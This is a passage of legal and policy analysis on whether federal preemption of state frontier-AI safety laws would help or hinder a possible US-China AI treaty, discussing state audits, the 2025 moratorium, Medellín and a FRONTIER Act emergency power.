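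The case for the states is partly that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" and said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". This experiment is limited for frontier AI because the same companies offer the same models in Illinois and California, so nobody can compare the two states' accident rates. But officials can learn whether audits find faults that frameworks miss, or whether a 72-hour deadline produces hasty and useless reports, while legislators writing a uniform law would have to guess.

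Preemption could help the United States make treaties if Congress replaced the state laws with something at least as strong. The United States could then offer China one reporting rule for all American developers and one office to receive the reports. It could also meet its treaty obligations more reliably. For example, if a treaty required governments to keep each other's incident reports secret and a state published one, *Medellín* suggests that a federal official could do little about it without a statute.

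Preempting state laws without imposing federal duties would leave American negotiators with only company promises to offer. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done this by blocking the only American laws written for catastrophic AI risk. A strong federal standard that states could not exceed would be less harmful, but it would stop them from testing provisions that a treaty might need next, such as the audits Illinois is testing.

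The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could also restrict a president who wanted to carry out a pause agreed with China. The bill makes that power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Each 90-day order requires a finding about a particular developer's model. A five-year pause on those grounds would take about 20 renewals for every model, so the president would need another statute.

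The best way for Congress to implement a treaty is to make its duties a national minimum and let California or New York demand more. Congress would also need to expressly override any state rule that would make the United States break the agreement, such as a duty to publish another government's secrets.
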